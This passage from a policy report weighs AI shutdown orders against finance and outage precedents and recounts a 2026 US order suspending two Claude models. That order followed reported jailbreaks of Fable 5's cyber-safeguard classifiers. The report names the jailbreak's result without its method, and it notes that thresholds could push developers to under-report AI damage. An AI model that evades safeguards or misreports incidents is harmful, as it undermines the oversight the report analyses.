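In July 2023 the SEC removed fund boards' power to impose gates under this rule and ended the link between weekly liquid assets and fees. *Money Market Fund Reforms* (SEC, 2023) gave two main reasons. The link appeared to have encouraged investors to withdraw, and it had made managers less willing to pay them from liquid assets, the reserve meant for a crisis. Managers had an incentive to sell less liquid assets instead, possibly at poor prices, to keep the fund's weekly liquid assets above 30 percent (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023).

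The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *SEC Adopts Further Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) that the SEC wanted to reduce the advantage of withdrawing first. The SEC also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets to 50 percent.

The SEC still uses a threshold. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of their assets, so that investors who withdraw pay more of the cost of raising the cash. Investors could still try to get out before a fee applies, but the fee doesn't stop them from withdrawing.

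### How far the case applies to AI

The gate rule suggests that giving someone discretion does not prevent a rush if people can see when that person gains the power to act. If a government could order an AI shutdown once a published measurement crossed a threshold, customers might expect a shutdown at that point, even if officials said they would decide case by case. The money fund studies do not test whether an undisclosed threshold would have been safer.

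But the run of March 2020 is poor evidence that customers leaving an AI model would set off a wave of further departures, because AI users have no deposit to withdraw. An investor who leaves a fund early recovers money that a gate might have trapped and leaves less cash for everyone else, whereas a company that stops using a model takes nothing from the other customers and may free up computing capacity for them.

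A slower movement of money in 2016 is a closer parallel. Prime funds shrank by more than $1 trillion that year as the new rules approached, and government funds, which did not have to adopt gates, grew by a similar amount. Gates were only part of the reason, because institutional prime funds also had to switch to floating prices. Still, these investors changed products before any emergency, much as Fei-Fei Li feared developers would avoid AI programs that someone might switch off. If customers responded to a shutdown law by moving to models they could run themselves, a shutdown order would reach fewer of the systems in use.

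AI developers might also behave like the fund managers who tried to stay above 30 percent. The House bill's threshold of $100 million in economic damage would give a developer a reason to make low estimates of the damage or to report it late. The Secretary could act on other kinds of incident, which weakens that incentive, but would still depend partly on the developer to learn what had happened.

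## Halts and outages that spread to dependent systems

A halt can do damage even if nobody rushes to act before it, because other markets and services may rely on whatever has stopped. Three stock market cases are well documented, from 1987, 2010 and 2015. Each time, trading stopped or slowed in one place and continued in another, and prices that normally move together diverged. For AI, most of the evidence comes from accidental outages.

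### October 1987: futures lose their buyers

Traders called index arbitrageurs normally kept the price of index futures in Chicago close to the price of the shares in New York. If the shares cost 100 and the matching future cost 95, an arbitrageur could buy the future, sell the shares and keep a profit of about 5 wherever prices moved next. These trades pushed the future up and the shares down until the gap closed.

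When the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system clogged around midday on 19 October, arbitrageurs could no longer sell hundreds of different shares at once, so futures lost some of their main buyers. Futures then fell far below share prices, and the gap put people off buying shares. At one point on 20 October the futures price implied a Dow of 1,400, although the index had closed at about 1,740 the day before. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms noted that the clogged system might still have looked helpful from New York, since it also made it harder to sell shares by computer.

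Few investors could make the profitable trades that would have closed the gap between share and futures prices. Many institutions that bought shares weren't allowed to buy futures, and many portfolio insurers were allowed to sell only futures, so the insurers kept selling them at a steep discount. Insurers that could switch sold shares directly, which carried some of the selling to New York.

Delayed payments also caused trouble. The clearing houses for futures and options collected $3 billion from their members on 19 October to cover losses, but under their rules they did not pay members with gains until the next day. A firm with a loss on options and an equal gain on futures therefore had to find cash for the loss before it received the gain. On 20 October two firms waited until after 3 p.m. for $1.5 billion, many hours later than usual. Some banks withdrew credit, and some market makers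 (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) cut back their trading because they feared losing their credit. The Federal Reserve had promised that morning to supply cash, and no clearing house defaulted.

The unplanned stoppage made the crash worse, but it was probably not the main cause. The Task Force estimated that portfolio insurance required $25 billion of sales, and thought that even a working order system could not have passed all those sales from one market to the other. It still preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", and warned that closing one market alone could destabilise the others.

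A shutdown order could similarly separate AI systems. Suppose a company uses one developer's model to write software and another's to check it for security flaws. An order that stopped only the second model would leave the first writing unchecked code, unless the company had arranged for both to stop together.

### May 2010: a five-second pause and an uneven slowdown

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell more than 5 percent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The futures and share trading regulators, the CFTC and SEC, described the events in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Two kinds of pause operated that afternoon.

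At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. They do this when the latest price is about to set off a chain of stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level. The price rebounded after the pause. In their final report that September, the regulators wrote that selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during those five seconds.

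The five-second pause is one of the better examples of a halt that helped. It interrupted a mechanical chain of sales and was too short for most traders to fear being locked in. No other exchange traded the same contract, so most sellers had to wait. Still, one recovery can't prove that the pause worked, because prices may already have been about to turn. The same mechanism stopped trading several times in autumn 2008, and comparing all those episodes would be a better test.

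Trading in shares was less orderly that afternoon. When a share's price moved too fast, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it to give buyers time to arrive, but other exchanges went on trading it normally. Suppose New York has buyers for 8,000 shares near the current price and the other exchanges have buyers for 2,000. Normally, a sale of 5,000 shares would barely move the price. If New York slows trading and the seller won't wait, the first 2,000 shares sell near the current price and the other 3,000 sell at whatever low prices remain on the other exchanges.

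CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, cited three companies as evidence that slowdowns on the New York Stock Exchange sent orders to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers. The exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, Accenture at 2:46:10 and 3M at 2:50:36, and all three kept falling while futures recovered. But CME Group had an interest in making its own pause look good by comparison, and the slowdowns applied only to shares whose prices were already moving sharply. The CFTC and SEC reported that some people thought the slowdowns drove orders away from the largest pool of buyers, while others thought they attracted new buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

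Before the market reached its lowest point, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, under a rule that allows this when another exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. NYSE Arca was the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and whose shares trade all day. About 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more were exchange-traded funds. The regulators hadn't established whether cutting off NYSE Arca caused the funds' steep falls, since heavy use of stop-loss orders could also explain them.

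A shutdown order against one AI company would resemble the New York slowdown more than the futures pause, because rival services would stay open. Users who can't wait would switch to those services, and some would bring kinds of work that the rivals had never tested their models on.

### August 2015: more than a thousand halts in one day

An exchange-traded fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They need reliable share prices to do this. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) that orderly trading in a fund requires a smoothly functioning market for its holdings.

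On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, many of those prices were missing. The New York Stock Exchange opened trading partly by hand on volatile days. Five minutes after the official start, it had opened trading in only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to SEC staff findings in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Displayed orders to buy or sell exchange-traded products (funds and similar investments) were more than 90 percent below normal in the opening minutes.

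Funds that owned the same shares then traded at different prices. The largest S&P 500 fund traded slightly above the value of its holdings until 9:37 a.m., while the next largest traded well below that value until 9:43, according to the SEC research note cited in National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)*. About 19 percent of exchange-traded products fell by at least a fifth, compared with less than 5 percent of company shares.

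Individual securities halted 1,278 times on August 24. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of those halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products. About 80 percent of such products had no halts. Missing share prices can't fully explain the disruption, because the price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly, although every share on Nasdaq opened on time.

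SEC economists Gerig and Murphy examined other possible causes in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (2016). They studied 926 funds, of which 231 paused at least once. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in trading were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds whose displayed orders had shrunk most were five times as likely to pause as those whose orders had shrunk least. The largest difference was for funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely, which were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least. Investors who want to get out of the whole market quickly tend to sell funds that closely follow the index.

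That evidence suggests that a fund's first halt usually resulted from the disorder. Heavy selling met few buyers, the price dropped and trading paused. The argument that halts then did harm rests on what happened when trading resumed. One fund of low-volatility shares first halted at 9:30:35. It halted four more times before 10 a.m., each time within about half a minute of reopening, and was open for a total of 77 seconds between the first halt and 10 a.m.

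NYSE Arca's rules made this worse. It reopened each fund with an auction, but for a fund priced above $50, the auction price could not differ from the last trade by more than 1 percent. The exchange later called its limits "too narrow" in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (Federal Register, 2015). Suppose panic selling has pushed a fund to $60 when its holdings are worth $66. The first auction can raise the price only to $60.60. If the price could move only in auctions, returning to $66 would take ten of them, or at least 50 minutes with halts of five minutes or more. A 3 percent limit, which the exchange proposed as a stopgap, would cut this to four auctions.

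ICI, the fund industry's trade body, similarly argued in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that the halts had worked but the reopenings had not. For example, some exchanges held customers' orders during a halt, while others sent them back to brokers. ICI's members sell these funds, so it had a reason to blame the exchanges' rules rather than the funds. Its criticism of the reopenings is still convincing because NYSE Arca admitted to part of the problem.

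The late openings also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering. The S&P 500 index still counted New York shares that had not yet opened at Friday's prices, so its largest fall was only 5.2 percent. Based on live trades elsewhere, the fall was about 8 percent, which was past the 7 percent threshold for halting trading.

### What computing outages show about dependence

AI has had no equivalent of these market inquiries, but outages at computing companies show how failures spread when many organisations rely on one supplier. The table lists the main cases, including two that began outside AI companies but cut off those companies' users.

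| Date | Where the fault began | Duration | Examples of what stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | CrowdStrike, a security software company | Faulty update live for 78 minutes; repairs took days | Airlines, hospitals, broadcasters |
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI | More than 10 hours | ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers, in part |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud, in Virginia | More than 14 hours | Apps, British banks, the UK tax authority's website |
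| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | X, ChatGPT, Claude |
| 3 September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok |

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update quickly, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many had to be repaired by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up with the backlog. Customers can therefore face disruption long after a supplier fixes a fault, and a government that lifted a shutdown order after an hour could not assume that dependent systems would recover as quickly.

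Amazon's outage shows why restarting can be difficult. The original fault, in the records that tell computers where to find a database, lasted less than three hours. When the database returned, the system that manages Amazon's servers tried to reconnect to huge numbers of them at once. The attempts took so long that they expired before finishing, and each expired attempt created more work. Amazon's engineers broke this loop by limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system in turn. An AI company that restored a popular model to everyone at once could face the same problem, since thousands of waiting programs would all resend their requests.

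Some customers also found that their fallback depended on the service that had failed. During the Cloudflare outage, many could not log in to route their traffic around the company because the login page used a Cloudflare security check that was down. ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many users on the same day, although their models had not failed. Using two AI providers gives little protection if both depend on the same third company.

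That makes it hard to tell what happened on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at the same time. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT. OpenAI later marked its problem as resolved, while Anthropic reported elevated errors. *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* (Schoon, 2026) first reported the outage at 8:07 a.m. Pacific time and gave an update on the services 42 minutes later. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) notes that some people also had trouble with Google's Gemini.

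One explanation is a fault in something the companies share. Another is that one service failed first and its users overloaded the rest. Journalists raised the same two possibilities in June 2024, when Claude and the search service Perplexity went down shortly after ChatGPT, and that case didn't settle the matter either. Complaint counts can't distinguish between the explanations, because they show how many people noticed a problem but not where those people went next. Minute-by-minute counts of each company's incoming requests could. If requests to the other services surged before those services failed, overload would be the likelier cause.

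There is no clear case on record yet of users leaving one AI provider and bringing down another, but there is evidence that providers can fail together. A plan that relies on switching to a rival is therefore less safe than it looks.

### If one of four providers shuts down

The remaining providers could cope with a shutdown only if they had enough spare capacity for the users who moved to them. Suppose four providers each carry 25 units of demand and can carry up to 30. If a government shuts one down and all its users move to the other three, those three would need to carry 100 units but could carry only 90, so 10 units would go unserved.

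Who loses service depends on how the three respond:

| Response of the other three providers | Their own customers' demand unserved | Demand from the closed provider unserved |
|---|---|---|
| Put their own customers first | 0 of 75 | 10 of 25 |
| Limit demand but treat everyone alike | 7.5 of 75 | 2.5 of 25 |
| Accept every request and fail | 75 of 75 | 25 of 25 |

In the second row, most of the people who lose service never used the model the government stopped. Some providers would probably prefer the first row, since they have contracts with existing customers. But a hospital switching from the closed provider might need the capacity more than a company using a model to write advertisements, and a provider can't easily tell.

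The third row can follow from automatic retries, because software often repeats a request that fails. If 100 new requests arrive each minute and the providers can handle 90, 10 fail in the first minute and return in the second, which makes 110. By the tenth minute, 190 requests are arriving and more than half fail. If the providers use computing time on requests before rejecting them, they have less left for requests they could have answered. Amazon's server system got into this kind of loop. Throttling prevents it by rejecting excess requests early and signaling software to wait before trying again.

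Whether the other providers can cover for a lost one depends on their spare capacity. Four equal providers can absorb the loss of one if each normally uses no more than three quarters of its capacity. In the example, each carries 25 units, which is 83 percent of its capacity. If each carried 22.5 units instead, the remaining three could just serve everyone.

The size of the closed provider matters too. If one provider carries 40 units and three others carry 20 each, and each again has a fifth more capacity than it needs, closing the largest leaves 28 units unserved, while closing a smaller one leaves 4. An order against the largest provider would therefore disrupt dependent systems much more than the same order against a smaller one.

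All of this assumes that users can switch quickly, and many can't. A bank may need to approve a new supplier first, and a program tuned to one model may work badly with another. Slow switching protects the other providers from a surge but leaves more customers of the provider that was shut down without service.

An order to shut down a single model is also less disruptive than the loss of a whole company. If the company could still serve 10 of its 25 units with an older model, the other three companies would have room for the remaining 15, and everyone would be served.

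### Why "off" is not always safe

A task can be more dangerous half done than finished or never started. Suppose an AI agent testing a company's network has to open a gap in the firewall, run its test and then close the gap. If the agent's model stops after the first step, the gap stays open until someone notices it.

A halt can also cause duplicate payments. If the model stops after an agent pays the 120th of 200 invoices but before the agent records the payment, the log will show 119 payments. A person or another agent working from the log will then pay invoice 120 again.

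Databases prevent half-finished work by grouping steps into a transaction, in which either every step takes effect or none does. If the power fails during a transfer, money can't leave one account without reaching the other. An AI agent's steps often run across several companies' systems, so no single database can reverse them all, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Programmers can still reduce the damage by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank rejects a second copy. They can also have the agent log each step before and after taking it, so that whoever takes over can see which steps may be unfinished.

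A shutdown order usually stops the model but leaves the customer's own software running. That software could detect that the model has stopped responding and close the firewall itself. But someone has to write and test that routine beforehand, and people tend to put off such work when a service rarely fails.

An agent should sometimes be stopped before it finishes its task. If it is deleting a company's files, for example, stopping it halfway saves the rest. Letting every agent finish its current job would protect ordinary customers, but it would also give a misbehaving agent more time, and an official might not know which agents were misbehaving. The danger of half-finished tasks is therefore a reason not to stop every agent at once, and it is strongest when investigators can already tell which account or activity is causing the trouble.

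Other services have no half-finished tasks to repair after a shutdown, but staff can't do the work by hand. During the CrowdStrike failure, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand and hospitals went back to paper, which was slow, but staff knew how to do it. By contrast, a bank might use a model to check 60,000 suspicious payments a day. A trained person might check 160, so the bank would need 375 people to replace the model, and it wouldn't have them on standby. Within minutes, it would have to either let the payments through unchecked, which would help fraudsters, or hold them all, which would leave honest customers unable to pay.

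### How much critical services rely on frontier models

Lawmakers reasonably worry that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but nobody has measured how much power companies, hospitals or emergency services would lose if a particular frontier model stopped.

Researchers have counted the organizations disrupted by an outage of other technology, but no comparable count exists for a frontier model. After the CrowdStrike failure, a team at the University of California San Diego scanned the internet for disruption at 2,232 US hospitals and found it at 759, about a third. In more than 200 cases, the affected services appeared to bear directly on patient care. The scans could not show whether patients were harmed, but the count did not depend on what hospitals chose to report.

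Surveys of AI use are more common. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that 75 percent of the UK financial firms that responded used AI. Large general-purpose models accounted for 17 percent of the uses, and only 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Firms rated 16 percent of their uses as highly important to the business. These figures are two years old, and today's would almost certainly be higher.

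Even a current survey would measure use, not dependence. It would count a hospital that drafts discharge letters with a model the same as one that sorts emergency calls with it, though a shutdown would merely inconvenience the first and could put the second in trouble within minutes. Some organisations also don't know that they rely on a model, because it is built into software they bought. British bank customers learned of a similar hidden dependence in October 2025, when a failure of computers in Virginia cut off their access.

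Past outages could lead people to underestimate or overestimate the harm from a mandated shutdown. AI services fail often enough that many customers have practice at coping, so they would presumably handle a shutdown better than one would expect from a simple list of users. But apart from the repairs after CrowdStrike, every outage in the table lasted less than a day, while under the House bill a company might wait a week for the first answer to its appeal. Customers also had no experience of losing models by government decision until the US order of June 2026.

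A fallback that works for a day may not work for a week. Suppose a clinic produces 100 letters a day with a model and 60 without it. A one-day outage leaves a backlog of 40 letters. If the clinic can write 20 extra letters a day once the model returns, it clears the backlog in two days. A seven-day shutdown leaves a backlog of 280 letters, which takes two weeks to clear, and some of those letters will have been urgent.

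## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest Claude models. Within hours the company switched both off for everyone. The US government had never forced a frontier model out of public use, so the case shows how a shutdown order works in practice better than any accidental outage does.

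### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was meant for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

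Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

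At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. They were offline by 10 p.m.

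An order aimed at foreigners therefore cut off Americans too. The House bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic could not tell which accounts belonged to foreigners.

### How much warning the company had

The 90-minute deadline cited in many reports applied to an informal demand that preceded the binding order. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) gives the clearest sequence. The White House reportedly called at about 1 p.m. and demanded that Anthropic disable the models within roughly an hour and a half. That deadline would have passed at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter came. The binding order allowed no time for compliance, although Anthropic took up to about four and a half hours to carry it out.

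The two sides describe those hours differently. A person close to Anthropic said the company received no detailed concerns before the order, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Senior officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since more than four hours passed between the call and the letter.

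David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to other reports, Amodei argued on the phone that the jailbreak was narrow. An official in a hurry could easily have heard that as a refusal.

Customers got no warning. GitHub added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant on 9 June and three days later posted a notice that the model was unavailable, "effective today" (GitHub, 2026).

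### The export rule behind the order

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has often done this to stop chip companies from supplying specific Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation written mainly to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world.

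It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Its users receive only replies to their requests, never the model's weights, and Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether sending a reply to a foreigner counts as an export. Lawyers disagree about the order as a whole. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress never designed these powers for publicly available AI systems.

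The government issued the order with few procedural safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The letter stayed secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would at least have had to consult two other officials, and Anthropic would have had a set way to appeal.

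The government probably used export law because it had no better legal tool. An executive order on AI security President Trump had signed on 2 June gave it no way to stop a release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times (in a report carried by The Irish Times) that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it kept the model from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using it for cyber defence.

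### The dispute over the danger

The administration argued that the jailbreak gave users access to hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. The National Security Agency examined Amazon's findings and concluded that users could remove Fable 5's safeguards, eWeek reported. An official said the administration left other companies alone because no other model on the market had reached the same level of capability.

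This worry had some independent support. On launch day, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute announced that the institute's team had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours and, with two more days of work, could sometimes make the model take several harmful steps in a row. The announcement, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), described "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

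Anthropic's harshest critics thought it had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus about a company that describes its product as a munition: "Eventually a government takes you at your word."

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government had tested Fable 5 before launch, and people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within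 the Commerce Department had approved it.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders who knew the findings broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw a copy, said the findings involved defensive work, not mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully automated attacks.

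Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak that Amazon reported. But even if that jailbreak was minor, the safeguards may not have been sound, and the British result suggests that more serious jailbreaks were possible. The government may also have known more than it disclosed. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not find out why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

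Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of these criteria.

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the June order. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth undercut that denial by writing that the episode proved he had been right to throw the company out. People outside the government cannot rule out that the dispute influenced the order.

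### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic sent a technical team to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

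Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. Only a few organisations used it, so officials could approve them by name, which they could not do for the public.

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and the system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

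*Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system that the government denies running, with rules that officials seem to make up as they go. Anthropic's promises were voluntary, so a later order could come just as suddenly.

Two unpopular conditions on using Fable 5 predated the order. eWeek reports that Anthropic had planned before the shutdown to introduce credits on 22 June. When the model returned, some developers accused the company of a bait and switch, partly because they would soon have to buy credits to use it. GitHub had also told customers in its launch notice of 9 June that Anthropic would keep their data for up to 30 days, although the Financial Times reported in August that the administration had imposed data retention rules that hampered the model's adoption.

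### Who lost access and what they used instead

Fable 5 disappeared from Anthropic's apps, its developer service, GitHub Copilot and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other general models kept working in all the products that already offered them, so most users had an obvious fallback, though nobody has published a count of how many switched.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that companies that had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically might be relying on Fable 5 without having chosen it. Others might have to check a substitute against internal policies or industry regulations before using it. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026), the software vendor Cosmic said that its product's design kept its customers' integrations safe, but it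 was also advertising that design.

The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. Reports of his claim don't name any hospital or describe any harm to patients. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so a hospital could have tried it but would hardly have had time to depend on it.

Cyber defenders had a stronger complaint. Stamos organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, asking the government to reverse the order. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, the best tool available for finding flaws before attackers do, for two weeks or more. They presumably kept Mythos Preview, an earlier version, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Losing Fable 5 probably mattered less to them, because its safeguards were so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day.

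Some of the loss to defenders continued after the order ended. Moussouris had warned that any fix for the jailbreak would make the model less useful for defence, and the new classifier does flag more harmless requests. No one knows how many software flaws went unfixed for longer as a result.

### Whether the order drove users to Chinese models

Commentators quickly predicted that the order would benefit Chinese developers, many of which publish their models' weights, which means no government can switch off the copies. Within days, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and contrasted it with models that "can suddenly become unavailable". Its shares rose more than 30 percent on Monday 15 June, Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

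The main evidence that users followed comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) measured each model developer's share of the text that users sent through OpenRouter, and concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's share. The table combines the shares of four other Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent).

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
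|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

Chinese developers' combined share of traffic fell from 67.6 percent before the order to 65.8 percent afterward, because the four other Chinese developers listed lost more than GLM gained. Unlisted developers had nearly 5 percent of traffic in the last week, and if most of that went to Chinese developers, the combined share would have risen slightly. GLM may well have taken more users from its Chinese rivals than from Anthropic.

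Anthropic's fall also looks larger because the comparison starts in the week when many people were trying Fable 5. Its traffic dropped from 5.95 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) that week to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, but it had been about 4.6 trillion in the week before the launch.

The daily figures are even harder to reconcile with users leaving Anthropic. The older GLM-5.1 had averaged about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. On the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after the order, it handled 42, 36 and 50 billion. Traffic to GLM jumped only on Tuesday 16 June, the date the same page gives for Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.2. Users who had just lost Fable 5 and wanted a Chinese replacement could have switched to GLM-5.1 before then.

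Z.ai can't have built a frontier model in the four days after the order, so GLM-5.2 must have been largely ready beforehand. It also cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5. The order probably helped GLM-5.2 win attention, and some developers will have tried it because Fable 5 was unavailable. But a new low-priced model would have gained users on OpenRouter in any month, since people use the service to switch between models.

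### What businesses did with their money

Spending records from Ramp, a payments company that tracks which American businesses pay for AI, cover more typical customers. In June the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4 percent, while the share paying OpenAI fell to 39.5 percent, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Among businesses that used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models, 93 percent also paid Anthropic.

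The share of AI-buying businesses using those platforms grew from 4.5 percent in January to 5.8 percent in June, or about a quarter of a percentage point a month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that it rose another 0.2 points in July. If the order pushed businesses toward open-weight models, it did not push them enough to speed up this growth.

In these figures, a business that halved its spending on Anthropic would still count as a customer. The figures also exclude foreign businesses, which had the most reason to leave.

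Revenue gives a better idea of the damage. Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* that Anthropic's growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Card data in Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* also fit a temporary setback, since Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI that month.

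Fable 5 sold poorly in its first month back, making up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Hammond's sources attributed this mainly to its high price, and said that by August customers cared less about political risk than about price and performance.

Customers' plans may have changed more than their spending. Kahn reports that the order convinced many customers, especially in Europe, that they needed a fallback for anything essential, and that more American companies were discussing open-weight models. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. A company can take a year or more to change suppliers, so spending records from July would not show most of any such shift.

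### Why the case says little about a rush

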